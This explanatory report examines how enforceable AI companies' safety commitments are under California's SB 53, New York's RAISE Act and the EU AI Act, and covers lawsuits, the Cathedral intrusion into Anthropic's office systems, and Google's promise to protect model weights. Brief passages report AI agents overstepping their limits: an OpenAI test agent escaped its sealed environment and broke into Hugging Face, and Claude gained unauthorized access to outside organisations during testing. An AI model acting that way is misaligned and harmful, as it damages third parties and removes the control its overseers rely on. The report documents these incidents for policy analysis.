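Kaplan's last objection is the most damaging, because it means the limit could change how developers build dangerous abilities without reducing those abilities. A broader set of tests would be harder to evade, but also harder for developers to agree on. Publishing the figures was still useful because it let outsiders compare two competitors on a measure one of them had proposed. But OpenAI had offered to negotiate limits with other developers, and had not promised to observe one alone if they refused.

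## Which AI commitments can be enforced, and how far to trust the rest

Some of the AI companies' promises now have legal force. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and in August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
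|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of the most advanced models, with the main duties on those earning at least $500 million a year | Largely the same companies | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, tell the state about serious incidents | Similar, with a shorter deadline for incidents | Assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, tell the Commission about the most advanced models |
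| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The attorney general and a new state office | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Action by December 2026 | A watchdog group has alleged two breaches by OpenAI | Not yet in force | Talks with companies since 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |

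### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI. The law requires developers to publish a report on each new model by the day of its release. That requirement would have settled the argument over Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

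SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a court can enforce a company's own policy. But the company still writes that policy, and it can keep its more ambitious promises in a different document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The promise to pause that it weakened two months later was in the voluntary policy.

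The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 twice. The first case concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. In its safety report, OpenAI said it was treating the model as highly capable at hacking as a precaution. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that only a model that could also work alone for long periods needed those safeguards. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

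OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but a law that holds companies to their own words works badly when those words are unclear, because a company can later choose whichever reading suits it. That also gives other companies a reason to write vaguely.

The later accusation is easier to check because anyone can see whether a document has been published. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported in September that, according to the Midas Project, OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models. However, the Midas Project cannot take either complaint to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can enforce the law.

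Developers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident to California, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law. That may encourage companies to be frank with officials, but customers may never learn what they reported.

### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version in March 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general can sue developers that make false statements or fail to report, but private citizens cannot sue under the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's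 *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. This could prove more important than the fines, because an office that can define a term does not have to accept a company's own reading of it, like the one offered in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

The European Union has the strongest enforcement powers. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and order a company to reduce a risk. For a company of Microsoft's size, fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide revenue, or about $8.5 billion based on Microsoft's revenue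 in the year to June 2025.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out steps companies can take to meet the Act's duties. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused to sign, citing "legal uncertainties", and its global affairs chief said the Code went far beyond the Act, ITPro reported. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does, whereas a company that declined to sign CISA's Secure by Design pledge had no such obligation.

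The European Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code, and that its AI Office has held technical talks with developers about how they handle risks. Such talks can correct a problem faster than a lawsuit, but they produce nothing that customers can read. The Commission has had its full powers for only four months, so nobody knows how willing it is to use them against a large American company.

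### Federal pressure on the state laws

President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to National Law Review. The order required the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court but could not repeal them, because that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. In September 2026, California was still monitoring the industry's compliance with state laws, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office.

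The administration has preferred voluntary measures. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, October 2026) reported that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out. A future Congress could still replace the state laws with a weaker or stronger national law. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, have stressed the need for regulation.

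### Promises that remain voluntary

The new laws cover some of the promises that companies made to the White House and at Seoul much better than others.

| Promise | Legal backing | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, and New York from January | Where to set its thresholds |
| Report on each model | California, by the day of release | How much detail to give |
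| Protect model weights | California requires a description of the protection; the EU requires adequate protection | Which defences to use |
| Mark AI-generated content | EU, from August 2026 | Which technical method to use |
| Stop if a model is too dangerous | California, but only if the promise is in the company's SB 53 framework. The EU can order it to reduce a risk | Whether to make the promise at all |
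| Research social risks, and help with disease and climate change | None | Almost everything |

The laws therefore help most in enforcing disclosure and least in enforcing the promise to halt development. This is partly because lawmakers can easily require a document, while a rule on when to halt needs an agreed measure of danger, which does not yet exist. But the promise to halt most needs outside enforcement, because it is the one most likely to cost a company money.

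### The lawsuits of November 2026

Two new lawsuits rely on older laws. Both followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, in an environment that should have been sealed. The agent got out and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In an August letter, a group of state attorneys general (2026) complained that OpenAI had run the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Testing without filters is reasonable, because the aim is to find out what a model can do, but it makes a secure environment essential.

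California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the case also concerns deceptive safety claims. That part of the case resembles the FTC's case against Microsoft over Passport. If the court treats OpenAI's statements as the judge treated SolarWinds', it will dismiss the general ones as puffery, but the specific ones could cost the company money.

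Public Citizen and three other nonprofits went much further on 12 November, when they asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they name five practices they consider unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence.

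Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the companies' own leaders. The plaintiffs quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that an AI catastrophe might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover.

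These statements make it hard for the companies to argue that they could not have foreseen serious harm. But a warning about the future doesn't prove that a company is breaking the law now, and a judge would need a strong legal reason to halt the work of five companies. If the plaintiffs won because of the warnings, executives could also learn to keep their fears to themselves, as critics warned in the SolarWinds case. The plaintiffs want a halt, so winning would not make the companies' existing safety commitments binding. Bonta's suit is narrower and a better test of whether a company has to mean what it tells the public about AI safety.

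### Whether a security record predicts an AI record

For promises that no law covers, a company's security record may be the best evidence available, because security and AI safety work face similar incentives. At Microsoft, the same chief executive and directors oversee security and AI, and they decide what managers earn. When a safety test delays a launch, the delay is obvious immediately, but the harm the test prevents may go unnoticed. Security repairs have the same disadvantage, and former employees say such repairs never earned anyone at Microsoft a promotion.

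Competition affects both kinds of promise. Andrew Harris says Microsoft feared losing its advantage over Okta, and OpenAI's safety framework allows exceptions based on what competitors do. Companies in both fields also control most of the evidence, which let Microsoft delay correcting its explanation of the 2023 key theft and let Google publish its Gemini report late.

However, different people work on security and AI, and a company can do better on one than the other. Google's login system impressed the Cyber Safety Review Board, but the company fell short on the Gemini report. A prediction of Google's conduct on AI based on its security engineering would have been too optimistic.

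There is much less evidence for judging OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. Neither has a record like Microsoft's, which includes a pledge, a decade of results and a government investigation. AI promises already make up a larger part of the two younger companies' history than security promises do.

AI companies also give access to more outside testers than Microsoft did for its login systems before 2023. Researchers can query a public model thousands of times, whereas nobody outside Microsoft could have checked whether it was replacing its signing keys. This access makes AI easier to judge, but mainly in how models behave, and developers still decide what testers see before a release.

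Harm from AI models is also harder to trace, which makes trust harder to justify. The owner of a stolen mailbox may eventually find out, but if a model helps someone plan an attack, or misleads many people slightly, investigators may never connect the harm to the model. A year without reported incidents is therefore even weaker evidence for an AI company than for a software vendor. Some AI incidents become public only because a developer reveals them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had broken into three outside organisations during tests, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. Anthropic was honest to disclose the break-ins, but they suggest that its test controls were weak.

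The type of promise predicts whether it will be kept better than which company made it. Companies mostly kept promises to do something visible within a short period, such as the 2002 Windows review, Zoom's feature freeze and the Seoul safety frameworks. They have less reliably kept open-ended promises to accept a sacrifice later, including Microsoft's promise to choose security over features and Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally. It makes sense to judge an AI promise by its type first and then adjust for the company. Microsoft's history justifies extra caution about what it tells customers after an incident, while Google's earns it some credit on technical security.

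### Model weights and the intrusion at Anthropic

A pledge to protect model weights concerns both AI safety and computer security, so a company's security record applies directly. Weights are files on servers, and companies protect them with familiar measures such as limiting access, keeping logs and isolating networks. Theft of weights has worse consequences than theft of a signing key, which Microsoft could disable within weeks when its own was stolen. A developer cannot disable a stolen copy of a model, and the thief can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

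In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. It was working under Anthropic's programme for outsiders who look for flaws. The agents got in through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for tasks such as sales and administration. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to Cathedral's draft report, as described in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

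Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's agents had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. A spokesperson said monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic cut off the access the same day and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

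The two companies also disagree about what the intrusion means. The Chinese report *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) describes Cathedral's view that weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the threat to national security, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had looked at as little data as possible.

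Each side had something to gain. Cathedral sells AI security tools, has contracts with three federal agencies and is valued by investors at $1.4 billion, so an alarming result was good advertising. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, by then head of security at the AI company Cognition, read the draft report at the Washington Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that managing outside software is hard for every company, but that Anthropic could have done better.

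Outsiders cannot confirm Anthropic's account, but if it is accurate, the barrier between its office systems and its weights held. That is the most important fact in its favour. But office systems matter too. The Russian hackers who read Microsoft's e-mail also reached some of its source code. Cathedral stopped after a short test, but a foreign intelligence service could have spent months studying Anthropic's internal messages for a route to the weights.

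The incident shows that keeping a promise to protect model weights depends on suppliers who did not make that promise, the danger JPMorgan had described in its open letter. Anthropic did not necessarily break its White House commitment, which was to invest in protecting its weights.

SB 53 also leaves a gap here. Fortune (2026) explains that companies must describe how they protect their models from theft, but must generally report unauthorised access only when it leads to injuries or damage. A spy who copied a model and used it quietly might cause neither for a long time.

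### A worked example: Google's promise on model weights

Google's safety framework recommends level 4 on RAND's five-level security scale for the weights of any model that could automate AI research. A company at that level should be able to stop most ordinary operations by the world's best state hackers, but not their top-priority ones.

The prediction to test is that Google will have the matching protection when one of its models becomes that capable, even if the extra controls slow its researchers.

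*Later incidents* provide little evidence so far. No theft of Gemini's weights has become public, but one could have gone unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The closest case involves Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in 2022. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He copied most of the files before Google made its White House commitment, and they were not weights, but he showed that an insider could get past Google's controls.

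*Outside reviews* are mixed. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought well of how Google handles signing keys, which takes skills similar to those needed to protect model weights, but it relied on Google's description. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only one of their three indicators on weights. Neither group tested the defences around Gemini.

Google's record on *costly decisions* is better, because it rebuilt its login system, though only after an attack. It also keeps the weights of its main Gemini models private, but it would do that anyway to stop competitors from copying them. There is no public example of Google delaying a model because its weights were not secure enough.

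Outsiders can't easily assess the accuracy of Google's reports because the framework recommends levels but gives them no way to confirm which one Google has reached. The late Gemini report gives reason to doubt that Google would publish bad news promptly, but it is not evidence of a false claim.

The promise meets the four conditions for a binding promise only in part:

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
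|---|---|---|
| Specific claim | Partly | Google names a level for each kind of model, but only as a recommendation, and does not commit to particular defences |
| Outside check | Partly | The EU's AI Office can demand documents, but the public cannot see them |
| Someone with the right to act | Yes in the EU, partly in California | The EU can enforce its own duty to protect advanced models. California can enforce whatever Google includes in its SB 53 framework |
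| Cost above gain | Possible in the EU, no in California | The maximum EU fine would be about $12 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns California's $1 million in about 80 seconds |

Google's promise deserves moderate trust, and more than any company's promise to stop development. Google would lose a great deal if a competitor stole Gemini, so good security is in its own interest. It also has skilled security engineers, and a regulator can impose a serious fine on it. A customer can reasonably expect Google to defend its model weights well against criminals and commercial rivals.

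There is much less reason to count on level 4 being ready in time. Google would have to slow its researchers just as they gained a model that could speed up their work, probably with a competitor close behind. If a foreign government stole the model, much of the harm would fall on other people, so Google's commercial interest would not justify all the protection the public needs. Google could let an independent assessor test its defences and publish only the level they reached, which would make the promise more credible without helping a thief.
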